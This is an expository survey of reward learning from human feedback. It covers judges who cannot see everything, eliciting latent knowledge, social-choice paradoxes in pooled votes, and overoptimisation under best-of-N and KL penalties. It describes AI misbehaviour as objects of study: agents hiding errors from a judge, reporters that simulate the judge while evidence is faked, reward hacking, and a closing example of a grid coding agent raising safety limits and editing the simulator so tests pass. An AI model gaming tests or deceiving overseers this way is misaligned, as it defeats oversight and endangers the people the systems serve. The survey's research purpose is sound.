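In the installation example, a success produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched on error-hiding. If the judge thinks a quarter of successes had it switched on, true returns of 10 for both kinds of success fit the votes exactly as well as returns of 9 without error-hiding and 13 with it, since $0.75 \times 9 + 0.25 \times 13 = 10$. Under the second set of returns, hiding errors averages $(13 - 8)/2 = 2.5$ and showing them averages $(9 - 5)/2 = 2$, so the agent should still hide errors even though the developers have modelled the judge's beliefs perfectly.

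In other cases the ambiguity disappears. In Lang and colleagues' example with the tedious log, any change that a reward function could produce would show up in the judge's choices.

They tested the correction on four simulated cases in which standard RLHF had learned a suboptimal policy. Using the judge's beliefs produced the optimal policy in three of them, though they attribute one of these successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. They also prove that a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns when there is no ambiguity. If ambiguity remains, a return function that fits the choices can lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the judge's beliefs.

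Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct a wrong model of what happened. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) proves a related result for the case where the learning system, rather than the judge, has to estimate the hidden state. The error bound has one term that vanishes as comparisons accumulate and another that depends on how inaccurate the system's model of its surroundings is.

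A judge is unlikely to assign a probability to every sequence of events that a log might hide. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program contains a security flaw. Let $\lambda(\xi)$ list the true strengths of the features in an outcome $\xi$, and let $\epsilon(o)$ list the strengths the judge believes they have after seeing $o$. If $R$ gives the value of each feature, the true return is $\lambda(\xi) \cdot R$ and the judge's rating is $\epsilon(o) \cdot R$.

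The ambiguity disappears if and only if every change to $R$ that leaves all the judge's ratings the same also leaves all the true returns the same. This holds if the true feature list of every possible outcome is a weighted sum of feature lists that appear in the judge's beliefs. The judge can be wrong about many individual cases, as long as their beliefs vary in enough ways.

Lang and Forré illustrate this with four features of code: security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. A judge rates four programs and misses a security flaw in one of them. Because the judge never believes a security flaw is present, the ratings contain no information about how bad such flaws are, and a reward function that gives a bonus for security flaws fits the ratings perfectly.

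Suppose the judge also sees a program with a flaw that the judge does notice, and rates it −4, while rating the program with the missed flaw 1. The judge believes that both programs are valid and differ only in the flaw. The value of a flaw must then be $-4 - 1 = -5$, so developers who know about the missed flaw can correct that program's score from 1 to −4. One detected flaw is enough to fix the inference, though the judge's rating of the other program is still wrong.

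This result requires developers to know which features matter to the judge, what the judge believes about each example and which features are actually present. Lang and Forré relax the requirement with a "covering model", which can reproduce every combination of true returns and ratings that the correct belief model allows. If the covering model leaves no ambiguity, it identifies the correct return function even if its features differ from the judge's. But a covering model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the correct model. Adding flexibility makes the model more likely to be able to represent the judge, but may also make it impossible to tell which return function is right. Lang and Forré suggest building covering models from the internal features of large language models, but have not tested the idea.

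### Reporting the truth or predicting the judge

Even if developers keep only the cases that judges can assess reliably, the network could still learn to predict what the judge will think instead of what is true. Every label would be correct, but the judge's opinion and the truth would match in all of these cases, so the labels would fit both.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu raised this problem in 2021 and named it eliciting latent knowledge. Their standard example is a diamond in a vault with a camera. An AI system predicts what will happen in the vault, and a second network, called the reporter, uses the system's internal state to answer people's questions. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares two reporters. The direct translator reports what the system's internal state implies about the diamond. The human simulator reports what a person would conclude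 from the camera picture. If the diamond is safe and the camera works, both say the diamond is still there. If a thief has taken the diamond and hacked the camera to show it still there, the direct translator says the diamond is gone, while the human simulator says it is there.

A reward model can likewise learn to score either how good a reply is or how good a judge will think it is. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two theorems about these two possibilities in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an agent honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable, and robustly capable if it gets the best possible score under its training feedback in every situation.

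Training feedback rewards agreement with the judge. If the judge makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, an honest answer to those questions scores worse than the judge's own. Every robustly capable agent, meaning one that always gets the best score, is therefore a judge-simulator and can't be honest. More capability makes this worse, just as the more expressive reward model did worse on medical questions.

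If the judge is always right during training but would be wrong elsewhere, the result is weaker. A training method with no preference among agents that do equally well in training may produce either an honest agent or a judge-simulator. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an engineer who labels programs as correct or incorrect. Even if every label is right, the data can't determine whether the agent will predict correctness or the engineer's opinion on a program with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

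The "impossibility" in the paper's title means that the feedback alone can't guarantee an honest agent. The theorem doesn't show that training usually produces a judge-simulator, and the experiments on inductive bias showed that real training favours some functions that fit the feedback over others. Training could therefore produce an honest agent, but something besides the feedback has to favour that outcome.

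The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies this problem, offered prizes for ways to make training favour the direct translator. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. One proposal was to penalise reporters whose answers jump when the system's internal state changes only slightly. For example, in a series of robberies, a thief puts a screen showing a fake picture in front of the camera, a little faster each time. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames, so the camera doesn't record it going up. The human simulator's answer then flips from "stolen" to "safe", though the robbery has hardly changed, while the direct translator still answers "stolen".

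The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a system that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting "not" into a sentence barely changes the internal state but reverses the fact, so the direct translator's answers would change sharply and the penalty could favour the human simulator. Other proposals limited how much of the internal state the reporter could use. They fail if predicting a person's opinion takes less information than finding the truth. The Alignment Research Center deliberately looked for worst cases, and these counterexamples describe systems that someone might build. They rule out a guarantee, but experiments would have to show whether real networks tend to report the truth or predict the judge.

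## When many people's preferences are fitted with one score

Annotators who never make mistakes can still want different things. If they do, there may be no single reward function that reproduces their votes, however large the network is.

Suppose a user asks for a wedding toast and a language model writes three, A, B and C. A third of people rank them A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B. Each person's ranking is consistent, but two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, a term from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences.

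The Bradley-Terry model reproduces these votes only if A scores $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ above B, B scores 0.69 above C, and C scores 0.69 above A. These gaps sum to $3 \log 2 \approx 2.08$, but score gaps around any cycle must sum to zero, so no scores can reproduce the votes.

A single score has the lowest loss when it rates all three toasts equally. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the votes unchanged, so if some unequal scores were best, their two rotated versions would be just as good. The loss is convex, so averaging the three versions can't increase it, and the average gives every toast the same score. Equal scores have a loss of 0.693 on each pair of different toasts, while predicting the actual vote shares would give a loss of 0.637. A larger network or more votes would not reduce this difference of about 0.057 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural).

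Equal scores are reasonable here, because no toast deserves to rank above the others. It is more troubling when fitting a single score produces a winner by a rule that nobody chose.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or a single judge's random errors. They describe an assistant that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their votes teaches the assistant to leave the grants out, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts the few who need the money.

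Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training on pooled votes ranks replies by their Borda count, which is the average share of votes that a reply wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited votes spread evenly over all pairs, and a network that can give each reply any score. At the lowest loss, no change to reply $a$'s score can improve the fit, which requires

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_c) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

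where $p(a,c)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $c$. The predicted wins on the left must match the actual wins on the right. A reply with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must have more actual wins too.

The winner by this rule can be a poor choice. In the table's example, adapted from the same paper, everyone votes for the reply they value more.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
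| Value to 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count (a reply gets half against itself) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Best-fitting score | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |

X has by far the highest average value and beats each of the others with 60% of the vote. The reward model still ranks Y first, because Y beats Z with 90% of the vote and X beats Z with only 60%. The majorities give a consistent ranking of X, then Y, then Z, but the log-odds around the loop from X to Y to Z and back to X sum to 2.2 instead of zero, so no set of scores fits the votes exactly.

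Without Z in the data, X would rank first. The order of the two best replies therefore depends on which weaker replies developers happened to include, and adding near-copies of Z would help Y further. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) reweights the Bradley-Terry loss so that near-duplicates share the influence of one reply, but including Z can still change whether X or Y ranks first.

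The Borda count also rewards strategic voting. If just over a sixth of the people who like X best falsely said they preferred Z to Y, X would come first.

Scores fitted to pooled preferences still rank replies by average value if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every reply. This fails when some replies divide people more than others, as X does.

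No other way of processing the votes can recover average value in general. Suppose half of people gain 3 from a reply and half lose 1. The vote splits evenly, as it would if half gained 1 and half lost 3, but the reply raises average value in the first case and lowers it in the second. Noise in individual choices helps only a little when preferences are strong. If 80% of users lose 0.5 when a reply mentions the grants and the other 20% gain 5, Bradley-Terry voters favour the mention 50.1% of the time. Raising the gain to 50 increases the average benefit from 0.6 to 9.6, but increases the vote share only to 50.2%.

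Average value isn't obviously the right target either. Averaging requires measuring different people's gains and losses on a common scale, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Developers have to decide what reward they intend when people disagree before they can ask whether training recovers it.

### Does a richer representation make disagreement worse?

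Dong, Yu and Poupart argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a more detailed representation of replies can make a reward model fit pooled votes worse. Let $\bar p$ be the actual share of votes for one reply over another. Let $\tilde p$ be that share averaged over all the pairs that the representation $\phi$ can't tell apart. If $L^*$ is the loss of a predictor that knows every vote share, any reward computed from $\phi$ satisfies

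$$L(r) - L^* = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

where $\Delta r$ is the reward gap. The embedding loss comes from treating different replies as the same. The agreement cost comes from fitting what remains with a single score.

In one of their examples, three replies form a cycle like that of the toasts, and two yes/no features describe each reply. A has only the first feature, B has only the second, and C has both. The table gives the average loss per pair of different toasts under the best scores.

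| Representation | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only, so A and C look the same | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both features | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

With one feature, B's losing vote against A and its winning vote against C average out to a tie, which a single score can fit. With both features, the cycle reappears, which it can't. Adding the second feature therefore moves the loss from one column to the other without changing the total.

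Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound,

$$L(r) - L^* \;\ge\; 2e + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell_\delta^2\,\bar P$$

$e$ is the average squared difference between $\bar p$ and $\tilde p$, and $\ell_\delta$ is the log-odds of a vote share of $\tfrac12 + \delta$. $\bar P$ is the probability that three random replies form a cycle with majorities of at least that size, multiplied by a weight that is smaller for lopsided votes. For the toasts with both features, the bound is 0.012 and the true figure is 0.038, averaged over all pairs, including each toast paired with itself. They argue that as the representation gets richer, the first term falls and the second tends to rise, so an intermediate size can be best.

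A richer representation can raise the agreement cost, but it cannot raise the lowest attainable loss if it contains everything in the coarser one and the part of the network that turns features into a score can compute any function. The network can then reproduce any reward available to the coarser model without using the extra detail. For X, Y and Z, a representation that can't distinguish any of them has a total loss of 0.136 per pair, all of it embedding loss. Distinguishing all three raises the agreement cost from 0 to 0.048 but removes the embedding loss, so the total falls to 0.048.

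The theorem doesn't contradict this, because it proves that a lower bound on the cycle term rises, and that bound can rise while the loss itself falls. The theorem also covers only rewards whose predicted vote on each pair is no more lopsided than $\tilde p$. That condition excludes the best fit for X, Y and Z, which predicts that X beats Z 74% of the time when the true figure is 60%. The condition can also allow a reward under a coarser representation but exclude it under a richer one.

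Dong and colleagues ran experiments on synthetic votes and three real datasets: joke ratings, sushi rankings, and human judgements of chatbot dialogues. They divided the items into groups that looked the same at a given level of detail and fitted one score per group. As the detail increased, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate level.

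Giving each group its own free score makes the scoring function as flexible as it can be. In the synthetic data, each finer grouping subdivides the previous one, so the lowest achievable total loss can't rise, and any increase must come from the fitting or from errors in estimating the loss. The scores were fitted by gradient descent with a small, shrinking step size. If the loss is an average over pairs, each group's share of the gradient shrinks as the number of groups grows, so a hundred scores take longer than five to reach their best values. Unfinished training is therefore a likely explanation, and because the problem is convex, it would be easy to test by running a solver to convergence. In the real datasets, groupings that don't subdivide each other could also contribute.

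The results for direct preference optimisation have a simpler explanation. In those tests, the researchers kept the policy fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group, without refitting them to the votes. Finer groups could therefore raise the loss just because averaging within them cancels fewer of the policy's existing errors.

A richer representation can still predict new votes worse when data are scarce, but that is ordinary overfitting and happens even when everyone agrees.

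Dong and colleagues also ask whether training the representation and the score together would find the best balance. In their model, each round fits a reward and then shifts the distribution of replies towards those that score well. They show that neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles is guaranteed to fall from one round to the next. In a ten-round simulation, the total loss rose. They also prove that the process can settle only where all the remaining replies have equal rewards, a point they call degenerate. But the process would also settle there if it went well and only the best reply remained. The result concerns repeated rounds with changing replies, so we can infer little from it about training both parts on a fixed dataset.

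### Reversing a unanimous preference

When people disagree about some pairs of replies, a reward model fitted to their preferences can reverse a preference they all share. Rawat describes a 2024 theorem in which Ge and colleagues proved that the best-fitting linear reward, a weighted sum of features, can violate Pareto optimality. This is the requirement that if everyone prefers one reply to another, the combined ranking does too. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) ask whether a more expressive model would prevent this. The preferences they consider can come from written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, instead of people.

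The table gives a small case based on their construction. Helpfulness has two votes and harmlessness has one.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| F | 1.52 | −2.04 |
| G | 1.88 | −2.75 |

E beats D on both principles. On every other pair the principles disagree, and the more helpful reply wins by two votes to one. The best-fitting linear reward gives both qualities a weight close to −1, so it ranks D above E, although all three votes favor E. With those weights, F and G score about 0.52 and 0.87 above D, which are almost exactly the gaps that fit the disputed votes best. D and E are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss. A reward for helpfulness alone would fit only slightly worse, with a loss about 0.002 nats higher per comparison.

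A more expressive model solves this case. If the model can give each reply any score, training ranks replies by their Borda count. A reply that everyone prefers to another wins at least as many votes against every rival, so it can't rank lower. But Hollender and Kraiczy prove that for polynomials of any fixed degree, the reversal still occurs on some other dataset. For degree 10, a dataset with 112 replies is enough. They prove the same for networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least 2, with suitable limits on the weights. So for every dataset there is a network large enough to avoid the reversal, but none of these fixed sizes avoids it on all datasets.

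Hollender and Kraiczy show that linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly and the two replies in each pair are equally far apart. Under these conditions, moving the reward's weights towards a direction that every voter approves of lowers every voter's loss. Developers can equalise the distances by rescaling, but this discards information about how different the replies are. Covering every direction evenly may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Even then, the model can go against a majority. This may not be a flaw, because strict majority rule would switch completely from one principle to another once the second had more than 50% of the votes.

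*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) replaces the loss with linear constraints. Any solution respects unanimous preferences, and majority preferences when these form a consistent ranking. The method requires knowing how the voters rank each pair, which is realistic for a handful of principles but not for thousands of annotators who each see a few replies. It also uses only the order of the replies, so the votes no longer determine how large the reward gaps are.

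### Scoring pairs of replies

Another remedy gives up the single score. Earlier pair models read two replies together and predicted which would win, so ranking 100 replies took 4,950 predictions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, instead process each reply once, turn it into a vector and compute the log-odds for any pair from the two vectors. In two dimensions, the log-odds that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ are

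$$|v_1|\,|v_2|\,\sin(\text{angle from } v_1 \text{ to } v_2)$$

Three vectors of length 0.895, spaced 120 degrees apart, reproduce the toast votes, since $0.895^2 \times \sin 120° \approx 0.69$. With enough dimensions, some set of vectors reproduces any table of pairwise log-odds. This is another existence theorem, so it doesn't guarantee that training finds those vectors. In tests on cyclic preferences, however, the trained vector model was almost perfectly accurate, while Bradley-Terry did about as well as guessing.

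Modelling cycles this way can make it impossible to represent an overall winner. In two dimensions, a winner can beat only replies within half a turn of it, and replies confined to half a turn can't form a cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle can't be represented alongside a reply that beats all its members. They therefore add an ordinary score to the pair term, which raised accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark only slightly, by 1.23% in the example they highlight.

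Without a single score to maximise, training needs another goal. The usual one is to find a policy that no rival beats more than half the time, known as a Nash equilibrium. For the toasts, this policy writes each one a third of the time. For X, Y and Z, it always writes X, which has the highest average value. But it would still always write X if X were worth only 3.1 to the 60% who like it, because the votes would be the same. X's average value would then be 1.86, the lowest of the three.

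Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average value can be lost when each person votes by their own Bradley-Terry model. They use the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value of the trained policy's replies. For Nash training, this ratio is about $k/2$, where $k$ measures how sharply votes respond to differences in value, and no method can guarantee a lower ratio. For RLHF, it is at least about $k$. If RLHF includes a penalty on drifting from the starting policy, the ratio can grow exponentially in $k$ or without limit, depending on which pairs people compare.

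Developers could also fit several complete rankings and keep them separate. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) does this for language models' own choices and recovers consistent rankings behind apparent cycles. If the rankings came from human votes, someone would still have to decide which ranking applies to which user.

### Predicting a distribution of rewards

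Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of values for each reply. One version outputs a mean and a variance, and another spreads probability over ten fixed values. Developers can treat a wide spread as a sign that people may disagree about a reply.

The researchers tested the idea on Anthropic's comparisons, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In the original data, the prompt usually showed which standard applied, so an ordinary reward model could use the right one. To hide this context, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the comparisons by the other standard. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

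| Reward model | Jailbreak pairs where it preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten values, both, no caution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values, both, judged by the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging each reply by a value near the bottom of its predicted range roughly halved the failure rate compared with the ordinary model, but lowered accuracy by two points. Harmful but helpful replies had wide ranges because they scored well on one standard and badly on the other.

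This approach also has drawbacks. It treats the values of two replies as independent, although the same person judges both. The version with means and variances can't represent a cycle, because the reply with the higher mean always wins more than half the predicted votes. Developers must also choose a rule for turning distributions into decisions, and the cautious rule that worked on jailbreaks can pick a poor reply elsewhere. For X, Y and Z, the 1st percentiles of the true values are 0, 1 and 2, so the rule would pick Z, the reply with the lowest average value.

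## What happens when a policy is optimised against the learned reward

Training moves the policy towards replies that the reward model scores highly, including some that score highly only because the reward model overrates them. The reward model's mistakes therefore affect which replies it goes on to score, so its average error on past replies is not a fair guide to its future error. Average past error is a fairer guide for a weather model, because its mistakes don't change the weather.

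Suppose a language model is equally likely to write any of 1,000 replies to a prompt, and their intended rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reward model scores 999 of them exactly right, but it gives the worst reply, whose intended reward is 0, a score of 10. Its average error is only 0.01 and it ranks 99.8% of pairs correctly, so it would do very well on held-out comparisons even though it gives the worst reply the highest score.

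The table shows the results of best-of-N selection for different values of N.

| N | Chance of finding the worst reply | Average score of the chosen reply | Average intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 3% | 1.24 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.85 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.69 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10.00 | 0.00 |

Up to about 30 replies, selection does more good than harm. After that, the growing chance of finding the worst reply outweighs the small gains among the others. The score rises throughout the table, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement. Researchers call this pattern overoptimisation, a common form of reward hacking.

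### From average error to the policy's error

How much an average error can hurt depends on how far the policy has moved from the replies on which developers measured it. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's average squared error on replies from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For any other policy $\pi$, define the coverage coefficient

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

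A larger coefficient means worse coverage. It is 1 for the starting policy, 10 for a policy that chooses evenly among the best 100 of the 1,000 replies, and 1,000 for a policy that always writes the same reply. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits the average size of the errors that the new policy meets:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[|\hat r(y) - r^*(y)|\big] \le \sqrt{C(\pi)\,\varepsilon^2}$$

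In the example, $\varepsilon^2$ is $10^2/1{,}000 = 0.1$. For a policy that always writes the worst reply, the limit is $\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.1} = 10$, which is exactly the error on that reply. So the inequality can't be improved without knowing more about where the errors are.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that this limit applies to every method that selects replies with an imperfect reward model. For any such method, there is a case where it falls short of a good target policy by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, where $C$ is the target's coefficient. Generating more replies doesn't help, because the reward model lacks the information needed to do better.

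Best-of-N selection often can't reach even this limit. It can choose a reply only if that reply is among the N it draws, so it raises any reply's probability at most N-fold. Its coefficient is therefore at most $N$, and the errors it meets average at most $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. But if $N$ is too small, it may not draw a good reply at all. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues bound the total shortfall by

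$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term falls as $N$ grows and the second rises, as in the table. The best choice of $N$ gives a bound of $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. If $C\varepsilon^2$ is 0.001, this bound is 0.1, while the limit for the best possible method is about 0.03. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-N scales this badly whatever $N$ is. Best-of-N does much better when the target policy doesn't need to raise any single reply's probability very far.

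### Replies with too few comparisons

Large errors are most likely on replies that annotators have rarely compared. In the bread example, suppose annotators compare A with B many thousands of times but compare C, the friendly wrong answer, with B only once. There is a 27% chance that they choose C. If they do, the usual fit pushes C's score to the top of the range the developers allow, and the system then picks C and loses 2 points of intended reward. The average loss is about 0.54 points, and more votes between A and B don't reduce it.

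Zhu and colleagues' four-reply case is of this kind. Their remedy is to score each reply by the lowest value that is still reasonably consistent with the votes. If C were 2.9 points below B, it would still win a single vote against B 5% of the time, so a cautious developer can't rule out a gap that large. The votes leave very little doubt that A is about 1 point above B. A's low estimate is therefore higher than C's, and the system picks A even when C won its only vote.

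For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, Zhu and colleagues turn this into a formula. If a policy's replies have average features $\bar\phi$, its cautious value is

$$\hat\theta \cdot (\bar\phi - v) \;-\; f\,\sqrt{(\bar\phi - v)^\top (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} (\bar\phi - v)}$$

The first term is the ordinary estimate. The second deducts more for features that the comparisons hardly cover, because the matrix $\Sigma$ summarises the feature differences in those comparisons. A larger $f$ makes the estimate more cautious, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse defined. The vector $v$ holds the features of a reference reply. Without a reference, the free constant in the scores could make every reply look highly uncertain.

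The loss from this method shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, provided that the data cover the best reply, even if they miss some bad ones. However, the method also rejects excellent replies that few annotators have seen. It doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, because it relies on a simple formula for the uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues suggest that keeping the policy near its starting point serves as a substitute.

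### Overoptimisation in experiments

In their influential paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied overoptimisation by using a high-quality reward model in place of people, which let them calculate the "true" reward of any reply. When they trained a policy against a second, learned reward model, the true reward of its replies first rose and then fell.

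Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, where the true reward is whether the answer is correct. They generated 20,000 replies to each problem with small open language models, then used four public reward models to choose among samples of those replies. With the smallest reward model, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose at first and then fell as the sample size $N$ grew, although the chosen replies' scores kept rising.

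They compared best-of-N with InferenceTimePessimism, a cautious method of their own. It accepts a reply with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, so even a badly overrated reply gets only limited extra weight. The method imitates a policy trained with a penalty on the coverage coefficient. With the right penalty, its shortfall is provably the smallest any method can guarantee, up to a constant factor, and this guarantee doesn't weaken as $N$ grows.

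The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single reply from the language model Phi-3-Mini. Each method could use up to 8,192 replies. MATH is a harder set of problems.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, cautious | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
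| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

Only the smallest reward model made best-of-N worse than a single reply, but the larger ones come from different developers, so size may not be the reason. The cautious method's advantage was clear with the smallest model on GSM8K and often within the margin of error elsewhere, even though Huang and colleagues used the best penalty strength for each case. They suspect best-of-N does well here because answers are either right or wrong. A task with finer grades of quality might show a larger difference.

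### What a KL penalty prevents

Developers usually limit overoptimisation by penalising the policy's Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. Liu, Shi and Sun explain that without this penalty, the policy may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. Stopping training early has a similar purpose.

The KL penalty works badly in the 1,000-reply example. With $\beta = 1$, the exponential weighting multiplies the worst reply's starting probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, before rescaling, so the policy produces that reply 93% of the time. A stronger penalty reduces this but also removes most of the benefit of training. The best $\beta$, about 3.5, gives an average intended reward of only 0.52, compared with 0.50 before training. Penalising the coverage coefficient instead can raise the average to 0.78, because a reply's weight then grows only in proportion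 to its score.

Best-of-N does better here, with 0.94, because the size of the error doesn't affect it. If the developers knew that no correct score exceeds 1 and capped the scores there, KL-penalised training could also reach about 0.94. The KL penalty is therefore most vulnerable to rare, very large errors.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how this depends on the distribution of errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose the probability of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$, so that one reply in a trillion has an error above a million. Consider a policy that writes such replies one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before. Because the policy has hardly changed, its KL divergence is only about 0.02. Its intended reward is also nearly the same, but its average score rises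 by at least 1,000.

If the errors instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, which is light-tailed, errors above a million are extremely improbable. The same policy would then have a KL divergence of about 500 million, so the penalty would easily prevent it.

Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. If the errors are light-tailed, weakening the penalty lets the best penalised policies reach arbitrarily high intended reward, but if they are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high scores while doing no better than the starting policy. When they searched for extreme scores in existing reward models, the results were consistent with light tails, the case in which the KL penalty can work. But they warn that future sources of reward may have heavy tails, since heavy-tailed distributions are common in practice.

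These results apply to unlimited scores, but any reward model has a highest score on texts of limited length. The penalty still isn't safe when scores are limited, as the single error of 10 showed.

### Several reward models, or new comparisons

Taking the lowest score from several reward models helps if the models make different mistakes. Suppose a second model in the 1,000-reply example also overrates one reply, chosen at random. The lowest score is then correct for every reply unless both models overrate the same one, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. But if both models learned the mistake from the same misleading comparisons, the lowest score is wrong too. *Helping or Herding?* tested such ensembles and concluded that they reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. It also found that models differ more when their pretraining differs. This suggests that an ensemble should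 vary the pretraining too, which takes much more compute than repeating the last stage of training.

New comparisons can correct errors that all the models share, especially if they include the policy's own replies. In the example, a random pair of replies includes the overrated one only 0.2% of the time, so 100 random comparisons have an 82% chance of missing it. Once a policy has learned to write that reply most of the time, almost any comparison between the policy's reply and another will include it, and annotators can mark it down.

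In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how such data affect accuracy. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and comparisons between replies from the policy they were about to train, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A strong reward model, ArmoRM, labelled every comparison in place of people.

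| Prompts with comparisons of the policy's replies | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on the dataset's replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |

Replacing half the data raised accuracy on the policy's replies by about 5 points and barely lowered it on the dataset's. A developer who tested only on the dataset would have preferred the model trained without new comparisons. Razin and colleagues found that such models, accurate on the dataset but not on the policy's replies, were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

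Even the best of these models was right about the policy's replies only two thirds of the time. The new replies also came from the policy before training, so they would not include the kinds of replies it learns to produce later. Developers would have to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes, and each round may correct one overrated reply only for the policy to learn another. New labels don't help with the annotators' own mistakes either.

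Developers can look for errors in the learned reward before optimisation exposes them. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking annotators to compare the pairs of replies whose feature differences the existing data cover worst. That might catch some errors earlier, but it would also use up votes on replies that no policy is likely to produce.

### How much a safe reward must specify

More capable systems can search more thoroughly, so a reward model that is good enough for one policy may fail for a stronger one. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that almost any fixed reward on outcomes would lead to disaster if a sufficiently capable system optimised it.

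One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It gets more reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages occur because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading is too high, so the agent raises the limits, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The agent is dangerous because it is competent. If it wrote random code, it would be harmless, because nobody would accept its changes.

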